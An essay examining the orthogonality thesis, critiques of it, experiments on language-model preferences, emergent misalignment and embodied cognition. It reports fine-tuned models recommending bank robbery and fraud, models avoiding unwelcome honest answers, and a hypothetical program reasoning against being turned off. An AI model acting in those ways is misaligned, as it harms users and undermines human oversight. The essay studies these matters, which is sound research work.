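AlphaZero's designers could have trained it to lose as easily as to win. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a much broader claim that any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. If the thesis is true, we can't assume that a machine will have decent goals just because it is very intelligent.

### The thesis and its qualifications

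In 2012 Bostrom wrote that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". If this is right, we can't infer an agent's final goals from its intelligence, or its intelligence from its final goals. A dim agent could be devoted to human welfare, and a brilliant one to calculating the digits of pi.

Bostrom claims that "more or less" any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, and he qualifies the claim because there are exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal may also have to be connected to the parts of the system that make decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. And if an agent can rewrite itself, some combinations may not last. For example, an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might soon make itself stupid.

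The thesis is also about what is logically possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal, including one that respects human beings.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, which is narrower than what some philosophers mean by "rationality". Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be superb at planning. Similarly, he argues that even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan brilliantly and lack the faculty for understanding them.

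This defence depends largely on how intelligence is defined. If we counted moral understanding as part of intelligence, the thesis might well be false in a world with such facts. Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly because he wants to predict what powerful systems will do, and a good planner can change the world a great deal whether or not philosophers would call it rational.

### Swapping a planner's goal

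The main argument for the thesis is that reasoning about means works for any end. An idealised planner chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o),$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is its forecast of how likely action $a$ is to lead to outcome $o$, and $u(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. As with AIXI, we can replace $u$ and leave the forecasts and the search for the best action as they were. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accordingly treats the maximising of expected utility as an assumption about how an agent pursues its goals, since it is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

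Suppose a planner wants to count as many grains of sand on Boracay as it can in a day. It forecasts that a counting machine has a 0.8 chance of working and would count 5 million grains if it does, and that a team of students would certainly count 3 million. The machine's expected total is 4 million, so the planner rents the machine. If we change the goal to giving as many students as possible a day's paid work, the planner makes the same forecasts but hires the students.

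Bostrom also draws support from Hume, who thought that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, an agent could have a desire strong enough to override them.

A goal is harder to swap in a system that has learned shortcuts. AlphaZero's value function encodes what it learned about which chess positions lead to a win. If we asked it to finish each game with its pieces in a symmetrical pattern, it would still have the rules and the search method, but its estimates would be nearly useless until it trained again. This is consistent with the thesis, which requires only that a system with the other goal could exist, and the same training method might produce one. But a trained system can't necessarily change goals and stay equally capable.

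### What is possible and what is likely

Knowing that a kind of mind is possible doesn't let us predict how often people will build it. Bostrom himself describes ways to predict a machine's goals. If its designers are competent, it will probably have the goals they intended, and if they made it by copying a human brain, it may inherit human motives.

The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether training yields arbitrary goals, meaning ones with no reliable connection to what the trainers wanted. Tarsney separates the thesis from what he calls *alignment difficulty*, the claim that it is hard to give an agent the values we want, or to be confident before releasing it that we have succeeded. He thinks it is still unclear whether alignment will be hard. Someone could therefore accept everything Bostrom says about possible minds and still expect nearly all real AI systems to be kind.

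### Heylighen's objection

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel challenges the thesis more directly. He argues that an intelligence separated from values could not cope with the real world at all.

He starts with chess, where a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game has about 60 turns. Checking every possible sequence of moves would mean checking $30^{60}$, or about $4 \times 10^{88}$, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A chatbot composing a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has even more possibilities, $10^{2000}$. Outside games and texts, there is no limit to what might happen next.

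Heylighen calls this the *frame problem*. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the term in 1969 for a narrower problem in logic, that of describing what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything. For example, a robot that moves a cup has to be able to infer that the walls are still the same colour. Philosophers later used the term for the broader question of how a thinker can tell what is relevant without first examining everything, which is closer to Heylighen's sense.

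Faster computers can't solve the problem, because even a computer made of every particle in the universe could not check all the possibilities. Traditional AI programs used *heuristics*, rules of thumb that cut down the search, but most of these work in only one field. The main general one is *hill-climbing*, repeatedly taking whichever next step looks best. To do this, an agent must judge unfinished situations as well as final results.

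Heylighen argues that living things make these judgements through their values. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can harm it. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignores the background. Values therefore filter for relevance, limiting an animal's attention to a few of the countless things it might consider.

Heylighen believes that language models avoid the frame problem in a similar way, because they learned human values along with human knowledge. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will look into machinery and materials. He puts the probability that it will propose human flesh as a raw material at zero. Developers could force a model to judge every step only by the number of paperclips, but he thinks this would remove the filter and bring back the combinatorial explosion. To eliminate every obstacle to its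 goal, the machine would have to consider an endless list of possibilities, including termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

### How much a simple goal can generate

Heylighen is right that an agent needs some way to ignore nearly everything. But in chess, his own example, an agent can learn what to ignore from a very simple goal. AlphaZero learned from a reward for winning which moves to consider and how promising each position was. With perfect estimates, a player would need to compare only the 30 positions within reach at each of 60 turns, which makes 1,800 judgements instead of $4 \times 10^{88}$ sequences. AlphaZero's estimates are imperfect, so it also searches ahead, but it still examines a minute fraction of the possibilities.

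The objection depends on using "value" in two senses. Because of the combinatorial explosion, a capable learner needs something like a value function, a learned estimate of what leads to success, but it doesn't follow that the learner's final goal must be rich or humane. A paperclip maximiser could learn that steel and electricity usually matter and that sunspots usually don't. The manager of a paperclip factory learns the same things, and can run the factory without being able to list every obstacle. An agent can also have a goal without being able to compute the best plan for achieving it, just as many chess players want to win although none can compute a perfect game.

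Heylighen's argument shows that intelligence and goals become hard to separate in any particular learner, because what it learns to notice depends on what it has been trying to achieve. This is why we couldn't give AlphaZero a new goal without retraining it. But this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since a learner with a different history could have had a different goal and noticed different things.

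Heylighen would probably reply that chess is a poor guide to the rest of the world. He distinguishes well-structured problems, such as chess, coding and proving theorems, from dealings with people, markets and ecosystems, where he expects extra computing power to bring diminishing returns. AlphaZero could work out what mattered because the rules never changed, every game had a clear result, and it could play millions of them. A machine can't run the world's steel industry millions of times, so it would need to get its sense of relevance from somewhere else. The obvious sources are evolution and the record of human experience, both of which are full of values.

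This reply is stronger than the argument from counting, but it is about which minds are likely. It gives a reason to expect that generally capable machines will learn from people and pick up many human values in the process. It doesn't show that a machine must adopt the values it learns about. A con artist knows well what victims care about and uses that knowledge against them. Human writing also describes many crimes, so a model that learns from it what is relevant will also learn what is relevant to a criminal.

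### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but deny that it supports the usual fear of superintelligent machines. They reconstruct the argument behind this fear from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis itself. They argue that the first concerns *general* intelligence, meaning abilities like ours but greater, while the second concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

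They don't think we can repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. People can step back from a goal and decide that something else matters more, as an adult does when letting a child win at chess. A machine with general intelligence should be able to do this too, and might revise a terrible goal. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might not, but then it is hard to see how it would become dangerous, since a chess program has no information about the world outside the board.

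Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. People who fear such a program assume it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but they also seem to assume it could not think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first thought and rule out the second.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the program could consider both thoughts but would accept only the one about being turned off. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. A program that measures importance only by games won will also reject as false the thought that something is more important than winning.

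The same reasoning applies to reflection on goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard it should nearly always keep its present goal.

Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it comes across if it refuses, and promises to build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser changes its goal because that leads to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses cases that depend on the agent's surroundings to reject a strong form of the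 thesis, which holds that nearly any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment. These cases don't affect the weak form, which requires only that nearly every such combination can exist in some environment.

Häggström answers the charge of ambiguity by arguing that an agent could reason about the whole world, including ethics and its own goals, entirely in the service of making paperclips, so instrumental intelligence may be enough for both premises. But this reply is partly true by definition. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't recognise a worthier goal and switch to it, Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. On this usage, nobody ever gives up a final goal because reflection has shown it to be unworthy. It is then an open question whether intelligent machines will have final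 goals in such a strict sense. Häggström admits that people may not, and he leaves some questions about objective morality unsettled.

In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) agrees with Müller and Cannon that pursuing a goal and questioning it are different abilities. But Chang argues from the orthogonality thesis that even great intelligence doesn't guarantee the ability to question goals. Chang therefore wants engineers to build in that ability as a separate layer, but concedes that a system trained on human deliberation may pick up some of it on its own.

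### Whether language models have coherent preferences

Language models are the most capable general systems that anyone can test, and researchers have begun to measure their preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models with 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and made it choose one. They presented each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

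They then tried to explain each model's choices with a noisy utility function, in which each outcome has an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$. The model should choose outcome $x$ over outcome $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right).$$

The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. If $x$ is better by 1 on average and both variances are 1/2, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

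The fit improved as models became larger, and their preferences became less circular. Preferences are circular when a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random between each pair would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

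Some of these preferences are disturbing. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. OpenAI presumably didn't intend this, so a model can acquire preferences that nobody chose for it.

More capable models also had more similar preferences, and tended to be more averse to gaining power by coercion. This is evidence against the idea that training gives models random goals, but it shows little about which minds are possible. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because their training text overlaps. If so, a capable model trained on very different text might have very different preferences.

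A model faces no consequences for merely stating a preference, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could do either a certain number of items or twice as many. When tedious and creative tasks required outputs of the same length, models usually chose the smaller number more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. The gap tended to be larger in more capable models. Training often rewards models for doing tedious work, so those rewards do not obviously explain this aversion.

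In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale, meaning they chose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. More capable models again had stronger and less circular preferences. Different models ranked types of question in much the same order, with a typical correlation of 0.79. They agreed less about work from different industries, with correlations of around 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models hardly agreed at all.

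Even a consistent ranking of outcomes may not be a goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They fitted rankings for seven models in four areas, and these predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. They told each model that if it won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that was sometimes near the top of its ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome had been on offer.

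| What the researchers compared | How often judges preferred the work in the first condition |
|---|---:|
| Preferred outcome, against a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal to make an effort improved the work in 25 of them. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did worse work when winning would have paid for something harmful, so they weren't ignoring the consequences altogether.

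The two 2026 experiments are compatible, because a preference can determine what someone picks without making them work harder. A diner may always choose tea over coffee but never walk any further to get it. But a final goal is something an agent pursues, so we can't infer from a consistent ranking of outcomes what final goals a model has, or whether it has any.

### Narrow training and broad changes in values

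Training can also change a model's apparent values in ways that have little to do with the subject of the training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training, called *fine-tuning*, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

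Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

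The examples alone don't explain why the change was so broad. "Write insecure code when asked for code" fits the 6,000 examples as well as "be malicious" does, just as two rules about the river crossing fitted the same three Mondays. The model's inductive bias must favour the broader rule, at least in part. The OpenAI team found a likely reason in a pattern of the model's internal activity that corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Reinforcement learning caused similar misalignment in another model, although a reward carries much less information than a written example. The team took this as a sign that the model may already have represented such a character.

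Later work supports the idea that the model's state before fine-tuning matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Varying the learning schedule produced no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned in general.

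The effect varies a good deal between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found increases of 23.1 percentage points on a measure of deception and 19.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. The models it examined tended to worsen more if they were better aligned at the start. It also cites studies that found weak effects or none in Qwen models with 8 and 32 billion weights. But *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code reduced alignment in two much larger Qwen models and two GPT models, each compared with a matched copy trained on secure code.

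These experiments mostly measured answers to questions, not how a model pursues a goal over months. Still, they are a problem for Heylighen's claim that a language model's sense of relevance comes with humane values. Robbing a bank is a relevant but inhumane answer to a question about getting money quickly. The fine-tuned models could still give coherent and relevant answers after their apparent values had changed, and the OpenAI team found that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the change caused by insecure code.

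Heylighen could fairly point out that the models took on the role of a villain, a familiar character in human writing, rather than an alien goal such as counting sand. This suggests that training on human text makes some sets of values much easier to reach than others. The orthogonality thesis allows for that, because it doesn't claim that all goals are equally easy to instil. But it complicates any attempt to set a model's values one at a time, since a model that researchers trained to give bad advice about cars also recommended robbing banks.

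## Whether intelligence needs a body and its needs

When a language model recommends robbing banks, researchers in embodied cognition think it matters that the model has never handled money or gone hungry. When they say that intelligence needs a body, they may mean that concepts depend on sensing and acting, that good decisions depend on emotion, or that goals depend on having a life to maintain. These requirements can occur separately, since a warehouse robot senses and acts without emotions or a life to maintain, while a completely paralysed person has both but cannot act on the world. Each claim also needs its own evidence. An experiment on emotion, for example, provides little evidence about whether thinking requires the ability to act.

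### Concepts from sensing and acting

In 1976 the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a system that manipulates symbols, such as a digital computer, has everything general intelligence requires. On this view the body only delivers information and carries out instructions. Melanie Mitchell notes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that neural network researchers later dropped the symbols but kept this view of the body.

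The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades against this assumption. A chair, for example, is something to sit on, and we understand sitting because we get tired and our knees bend. A programmer who tried to write all this down as facts would never finish. Dreyfus therefore saw common sense as the great obstacle for AI, and complained that researchers counted every small improvement in a program as a step towards real intelligence. Mitchell repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

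Rodney Brooks came to a similar view by building robots. He connected sensors to motors through layers of simple routines, so a robot could avoid a wall without a map by repeatedly checking where the wall was. According to Ma and Narayanan's *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), Brooks held that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that internal models just make it more practical.

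The history of AI gave Dreyfus and Brooks some support. Programs played board games at an adult level long before robots could see and move as well as a one-year-old. This contrast is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. His explanation was that evolution has refined perception and movement for a billion years, but deliberate reasoning for much less time.

Mitchell also points out that the brain structures that control thinking have rich links to those that control the senses and muscles, and that everyday language describes abstract things in physical terms, as when we grasp an idea or prices climb. This is good evidence about how people think, but another kind of system might acquire its concepts differently.

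To judge that, we need to know what sensing and acting contribute. One answer is that they connect symbols to things. Someone who knows no Hungarian cannot learn it from a Hungarian dictionary alone, because every word is defined using other Hungarian words. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*. *Grounding* a symbol means giving it meaning by tying it to something other than symbols. Seeing and using chairs would ground the word "chair", but there may be other ways to ground a word.

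### Emotion and the Iowa card game

The neurologist Antonio Damasio based his case that emotion matters to decision-making on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. One patient, known as EVR, lost this area on both sides of his brain because of a tumour. He still did well on tests of memory, attention and reasoning, but he could no longer plan ahead and kept choosing unsuitable friends and business partners. He and similar patients also had difficulty expressing emotion and experiencing feelings.

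Damasio's explanation, the *somatic marker hypothesis*, is that a bodily reaction based on past experience marks each option we consider as good or bad, and we then think carefully only about the promising ones. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) review the evidence in *The somatic marker hypothesis*. Most of it comes from the Iowa gambling task, a card game that Damasio's laboratory designed.

A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists the payoffs for the first ten cards in each deck.

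| Deck | Payment per card | Losses in the first ten cards | Net result |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| A | $100 | $150, $200, $250, $300 and $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250 once | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $50 five times | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250 once | +$250 |

The bad decks look better at first. Deck B pays $800 over its first eight cards, twice as much as deck D, but its ninth card takes away $1,250.

In 1994 the Iowa researchers compared six patients with 44 healthy volunteers. The volunteers gradually moved to the good decks, while the patients went on preferring the bad ones. In a 1996 experiment, the researchers also measured the players' skin conductance, which increases with sweating. Both groups reacted to wins and losses, but only the healthy players began to sweat more *before* choosing from a bad deck.

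The following year the researchers interrupted the game every ten cards to ask players what they knew. They reported that healthy players began to sweat ahead of bad choices, and to choose well, before they could say what was going on. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly, so knowledge alone did not seem to be enough.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa researchers' questions had been too vague. They had 20 students rate each deck, name the one they would choose if they had to stick with it, and estimate its wins and losses. Nearly every student who chose well could also report knowledge that justified the choice. The students knew which decks were best more reliably than they chose them. Maia and McClelland concluded that unconscious markers aren't needed to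 explain how healthy people play.

According to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* (2015), defenders reply that somatic markers can be conscious and can work alongside reasoning. This is a fair reading of Damasio, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a conscious gut feeling and a conscious belief will often lead a player to the same deck.

Anticipatory sweating was only weakly correlated with success. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies of healthy players and found a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in performance. In eight studies that compared good and bad decks, the effect was only 0.10, and the researchers think publication bias is likely.

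Healthy players don't choose especially well either. Chiu and colleagues reanalysed Maia and McClelland's data and found that players took 22 to 27 of their 100 cards from deck B but fewer than 15 from deck A, although the two decks are equally bad in the long run. Players seem to like frequent wins, and neither unconscious wisdom nor accurate knowledge of the decks would explain that preference.

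The patients' difficulties are real, but the game doesn't show that signals from the body cause good decisions. Because the bad decks start well, players have to reverse an early preference, and brain damage might interfere with that directly. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) goes further, arguing that the evidence is overwhelmingly against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotions.

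Damasio's own theory includes an "as-if loop", in which the brain predicts a bodily reaction and uses the prediction to decide without waiting for the body. A decision-maker therefore needs a quick estimate of how good each option is. AlphaZero, which has no body, gets one from its value function. A capable agent may well need something that plays this role of emotion, but the card game gives us little reason to think that the agent must feel it.

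### Goals from staying alive

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used the word *autopoiesis*, or self-production, for the way living things constantly rebuild their own parts. A cell makes the proteins and membranes that allow it to keep making them, and it dies if this process stops. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen argues that value began with this process. Whatever helps it continue is good for the organism, and whatever threatens it is bad. Unlike a river, which does nothing to find more water in a drought, a bacterium changes direction when it senses that food is becoming scarcer.

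Heylighen calls AI systems *allopoietic* because they produce something other than themselves, such as an answer to a question. Technicians keep the data centre running, and the electricity supply plays no role in a model's decisions. He concludes that models have acquired preferences but no inherent values, and can form goals only to serve goals that users give them.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) reach a similar view by asking where rewards come from. An animal's rewards come from its bodily needs, and its needs come from evolution, but evolution can't begin until something maintains and copies itself. Hamidi and Deacon therefore trace agency to self-maintenance. A candle flame doesn't maintain itself in this sense, since it uses up what keeps it burning. They propose a molecular system in which one process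 makes catalysts and another builds a container around them, so that each process keeps the other going.

This is a plausible account of how the first goals arose, but it doesn't follow that every later goal must arise in the same way. AlphaZero steered towards wins because DeepMind rewarded it for winning. An agent that has to run a website for a year has a reason to keep its server working, even without an innate fear of death. Heylighen would say that this reason still depends on somebody else's goal. He is right, but the agent might protect the server as effectively as if the goal were its own.

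### Turning a need into a reward

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, show how a learner could derive rewards from its bodily needs. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar, has an ideal level called its *set point*. The *drive* is the distance from the set point. For a single quantity $h$ with set point $h^*$, the simplest version is

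$$D(h) = |h^* - h|.$$

The reward for an outcome that changes $h$ by $k$ is the resulting fall in drive:

$$r = D(h) - D(h+k).$$

Suppose a chilled mouse has a temperature of 35 °C and a set point of 37 °C, so its drive is 2. It moves to a warm spot and warms by 1.5 degrees. The drive falls to 0.5, so the reward is 1.5. If the mouse stays and warms by another 1.5 degrees, it passes its set point and reaches 38 °C. The drive rises to 1, so the same amount of warming now gives a reward of −0.5.

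Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point, provided that it discounts later rewards. If we divide time into steps, with discount factor $\gamma$ and a drive of $D_t$ after $t$ steps, the total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t.$$

The mouse can't change its starting drive, $D_0$, so it can raise the total only by reducing its later drives. Without discounting, the rewards up to any moment add up to the starting drive minus the current one. A mouse that nearly froze on its way to 37 °C would earn as much reward as one that warmed up directly. Such a reward is potential-based, like those trainers use for shaping, and gives no reason to prefer one route over another.

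A learner with this reward can also prepare for a need before it arises. In one experiment, a distinctive signal preceded animals' daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents also learned this anticipatory response.

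The general formula for drive covers several needs at once:

$$D = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}.$$

With $n=4$ and $m=2$, if an animal is short of food by 4 units and of nothing else, eating one unit reduces its drive from 16 to 9, a reward of 7. If it is short by only 2 units, the reward is 3, so food is worth more to a hungrier animal. But if the animal that is 2 units short of food is also 4 units short of water, the reward for eating one unit of food is less than 0.5.

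These formulas don't require a biological body. The quantity $h$ could be a battery's charge or a number in a program, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies the approach to artificial agents. Even in animals, the reward seems to depend on predictions about the body based on sensory signals. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to use a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount to the stomach.

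The formulas also allow any set point. An engineer could choose a temperature of 37 °C or a warehouse stock of 10,000 paperclips. With 4,000 paperclips, the agent would have a drive of 6,000 and would find each new paperclip rewarding, much as the orthogonality thesis predicts. Unlike Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, it would have no reason to make more once it had 10,000.

Hamidi and Deacon object that many needs are limits to stay within rather than distances to minimise. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death below some level resembles the taxi firm with an energy limit, whose preferences no reward could represent. The formula also leaves out why temperature matters to the mouse, which is that the mouse dies if it gets too cold. A program will keep running even if $h$ falls to minus a million, unless someone has written it to stop.

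### Grounding without a body

Mitchell argues against the idea of "pure intelligence", meaning intelligence without emotions, irrationality or bodily needs, which she thinks underlies stories about paperclip maximisers. She argues that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system in which emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense are closely connected, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of separating pure rationality from the rest. She concludes only that it is "not at all clear" that these attributes can be separated. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who takes the separation for granted, but evidence about how human intelligence evolved places few limits on what engineers can build.

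Ma and Narayanan reply that intelligence requires grounding but no body. They define intelligence by four abilities: motivation, prediction, understanding causes and learning from experience. They argue that only prediction can do without grounding, because language models predict text very well from its statistics. An agent can't be motivated unless something outside its symbols makes some states better than others, and it can't learn what its actions cause unless its surroundings respond consistently. But those surroundings can be digital. For example, a program that edits a file and runs the code can learn from whether the code works.

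They answer the argument from autopoiesis in the same way. They write that survival is "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" and that a sufficiently complex digital task could replace it.

Ma and Narayanan's main example is an imaginary language model that has to earn money online. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares the returns and does more of whatever pays best. A cooperative human transfers money and passes the checks that websites use to keep bots out. The human only follows instructions, but the agent still relies on a human body for the steps that need one. The argument also depends heavily on the definition of intelligence. Ma and Narayanan treat emotion and the ability to create new goals as human properties that intelligence doesn't require, and many of their opponents would reject that definition.

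Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, hypothesise instead that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They point out that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of animals such as chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with our own. Ma and Narayanan answer that we can't infer what intelligence requires from the fact that all existing examples are organisms. The examples could share a feature, such as containing water, that intelligence doesn't require.

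The two groups disagree partly because they define embodiment differently. Ma and Narayanan define it as being present in physical space. Fellous and colleagues include simulated systems if they sense and act in a feedback loop, have a body with physical constraints, and keep an identity over time. A virtual robot in a realistic virtual world can therefore be embodied by Fellous and colleagues' definition but not by Ma and Narayanan's.

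### Proofs and a simulated humanoid

Both papers appeared in January 2026, and AI systems have since provided some relevant evidence. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991 (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). Both proofs come with versions that a computer can check.

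A system therefore doesn't need a body of its own to reason about very abstract things. This is only weak evidence against Mitchell's view, because in 2021 she already listed complex mathematics among the tasks that are relatively easy for machines. Conversation is stronger evidence against it, because she listed it among the hardest tasks and language models now converse fluently without bodies. The proofs also fit Ma and Narayanan's account, since proof-checking software can provide grounding by accepting or rejecting each step under rules that the model cannot change.

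Movement is a harder test. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, put general-purpose language models in control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. The humanoid is a body by Fellous and colleagues' definition, so this isn't intelligence without a body. But the result does suggest that a model can learn much of what it needs to control a body before it has one. Models now solve mathematical problems that defeated experts for decades, yet the best one in this test failed about four in ten attempts to use a simulated body, which is roughly the contrast Moravec described.

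All these models learned from text written by people with bodies. People know that wet tiles are slippery, for example, because they have walked on them. A defender of embodied cognition can therefore argue that the models' concepts depend on the writers' bodies. This may be true, but it is a much weaker claim than Dreyfus's or Brooks's, because it implies only that the training data came from creatures with bodies, not that every thinker must have one. To test it, we would need a generally capable system that had learned nothing from embodied creatures. AlphaZero, which used no records of human play, is too narrow to settle the question.

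Fellous and colleagues could also reply by distinguishing "simulated" from "actual" general intelligence. They suggest that language models may already show the first, and that embodiment may be the key to the second. If nothing a disembodied system did could count as actual intelligence, no evidence could count against their hypothesis. But they name some features they consider crucial, including short-term adaptation, memory and the ability to reorganise one's own control systems. If a system without a body acquired all of these, they would have good reason to change their minds.

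### Feeling and vulnerability

Heylighen accepts that a robot with sensors and motors could in principle solve the symbol grounding problem, but he doubts that it would feel anything. In his view, feeling something means experiencing a situation as good or bad for one's own life, which requires a life that the situation can affect. A robot consists mostly of hard, inert material and needs only electricity. A language model does nothing between inputs. If it writes that a remark makes it anxious, the only trace is in the text of that conversation, whereas a person's anxiety also changes their hormones, muscles and digestion.

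The lack of a lasting trace is weak evidence that nothing was felt. A patient who takes a drug that blocks memory may remember nothing of a procedure that hurt at the time. Heylighen's stronger point is that the model had nothing at stake.

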